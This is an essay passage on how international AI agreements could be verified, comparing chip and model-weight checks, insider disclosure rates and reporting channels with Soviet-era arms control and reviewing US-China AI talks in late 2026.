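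The third goal is to make sure that the model a government tests is the one the developer uses. The 9M729 dispute shows why this matters, because the closed canister Russia displayed revealed little about the missile it had flown. For AI, a protected area of a chip could confirm that the weights being tested are identical to those in use, without revealing them. Even then, the test could miss a dangerous ability, because the science of testing models is still young.

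Most of these methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart think that verification of many agreements would be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Access was often the hardest thing to get from the Soviets, especially at the military biological laboratories. Their argument is strongest for chips in declared data centers, where the inspectors' job would be much like counting missiles. It is much weaker for automated research, where a visit might work no better than the visits to Biopreparat did.

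### How much insiders could add

The Soviet biological program lost about one senior defector per million person-years. At that rate, over three years (3,000 person-years), a secret AI project with 1,000 employees would have about a 0.3 percent chance of losing one. The margin of error is very wide, so the chance could be anywhere from under 0.01 percent to about 2 percent. The rate for Biopreparat's scientists and engineers alone, who were more likely to understand their work, gives an estimate of a little over 2 percent. An agreement that relied on defectors to reveal violations would therefore miss nearly every violation of this size.

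AI companies may leak far more than Biopreparat did, because their employees can usually resign, travel, join a competitor or call a journalist, and Soviet scientists could do almost none of these things. If insiders disclosed secrets at the rough rate of the Russian chemists of 1991 to 1993, who could go to the press, a project of 1,000 people would have about a 9 percent chance of a disclosure in three years. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the rate would have to be more than 200 times the original Soviet rate. Such an increase is possible, but nobody has measured the rate for a secret AI project.

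Ordinary leaks from technology companies are an imperfect guide to how often insiders would report treaty violations, because telling a competitor about a new training method is a different act. If a government took over an AI project and imposed military secrecy, the rate at which Soviet insiders reported violations would become more relevant. Even then, secrecy might fail in other ways, such as through espionage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work by Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb.

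Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to be effective, while Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness would depend on how many people took part in the violation and how loyal they were. The Soviet evidence supports the more cautious view for a state project but is less informative about a private company. Legal protection would help most where employees know about a violation but fear prison or the loss of their careers, and it cannot help those who believe a cover story. A good program would also give employees a confidential way to reach outside experts, which Vladimir Uglev lacked.

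Automation could weaken this source of evidence, because fewer people will know what a project is doing if AI systems take over most of the research. With 100 employees instead of 1,000, the three-year estimate at the Soviet rate falls to about 0.03 percent. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had removed this behavior.

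### Where the comparison with arms control weakens

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear weapons recur in these works: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the danger of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defense of studying the history, but the differences still limit which methods governments can borrow.

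The most serious difference between missiles and AI models is probably that models can be copied. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and still have another copy of its weights. An agreement would therefore do better to control the chips needed to run a dangerous model than to require the model's deletion. Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping weights inside closely monitored, highly secure data centers. Neither method would have much effect once a developer had released a model's weights to the public.

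*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI also differs in what inspectors can measure. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a radiation detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from the outside, by the neutrons from their warheads. There is no equivalent test for whether an AI model will cause harm, and methods for studying models' internal workings do not yet give conclusive answers. This objection applies mainly to rules about what models can do, since inspectors can still count chips and measure electricity.

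AI also changes so fast that it is hard to get timely warning of a violation. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, at least two years after work began, but it was still years from operating. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data center facility took about four months. At that pace, a country could build six in a row in two years, so a delay in detection that did little harm in 1983 would be far too long for AI.

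For the same reason, Finke recommends only four months' notice before a country leaves an AI agreement. In his example, a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and the members need time to respond. He also found that none of the earlier treaties he surveyed, including the ABM Treaty, START and the BWC, specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. He proposes a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

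Finke argues that those conditions should above all track the real risk accurately, and he ranks ease of checking below both accuracy and national sovereignty. The Soviet cases suggest that ease of checking should rank higher. The BWC banned nearly what it aimed to prevent, but compliance was very hard to check. The rule on radars was a crude substitute for its aim, yet it led to the clearest American finding of a violation. A condition such as "researchers can now develop AI safely" would be hard to apply if one government said it had been met and another disagreed.

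Private ownership of AI companies could help verification by giving employees more freedom to speak. But a government might not know everything its companies were doing and could make a false declaration in good faith. Companies would also resist exposing their trade secrets, as Pfizer did when Russian inspectors wanted to visit its plants in 1994.

Governments also have secrets to protect. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technologies required much more trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. The methods that would let inspectors check an AI model without seeing it are meant to reduce this risk. They would depend on both governments trusting the devices used, which is easier than trusting each other but still difficult.

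Good verification would also leave open Iklé's question of what happens after a violation is detected. Finke assumes that a country that broke an AI agreement would suffer mainly from damage to its reputation. The risk of such damage did not stop the Soviet biological program. Under some proposals, each member would hold a key to the others' AI hardware and could halt their work by withholding it. This would be a much stronger response to a violation, but a government might reasonably fear that a rival would withhold the key for other reasons.

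### Promises and talks in late 2026

By late 2026 the United States and China had opened official talks on AI risks but had not agreed to limit computing power or training. The most specific commitments came from American companies. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A permanent presence could reveal more than occasional visits, as the American post at the Votkinsk missile factory did. But evaluators chosen by a company would not satisfy a foreign government.

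Six companies, including those two, also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that month. They later agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. They promised minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. None of this would let China verify whether an American company was keeping an international agreement, but it could produce auditors and methods that a later agreement might use.

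The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI.

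Trump was much less interested in limits or inspections. After the September summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." Finke puts the lead at about seven months. With either lead, Washington has a reason to guard its secrets and Beijing has a reason to suspect that a freeze would preserve the American advantage. Hatz reports a similar explanation for why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

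In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said.

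This promise is weaker than any of the Soviet commitments on nuclear arms. It did not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as "major". The rule concerns a decision inside a military headquarters, so satellites could not check it. Even an honest government might disagree with its rival about whether an officer who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds had really been involved.

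The incident channel is a more practical start, but the two sides still have to decide what to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, called for rules on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if a government failed to report. It also called for the two countries to agree on what makes a risk "major". These questions are worth settling early, because the missing definitions in SALT II's rule on encryption caused years of argument.

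The Taiwanese report gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the wider relationship as still fragile, with new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak shows that a reporting channel can do little by itself. In 1980 the United States could ask the Soviet Union about the outbreak, but outside scientists could not check the answer in the city until 1992. A reporting channel for AI could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if both governments reported honestly. To detect a false report, they would also need an agreed way to examine the computer records and question the people involved.
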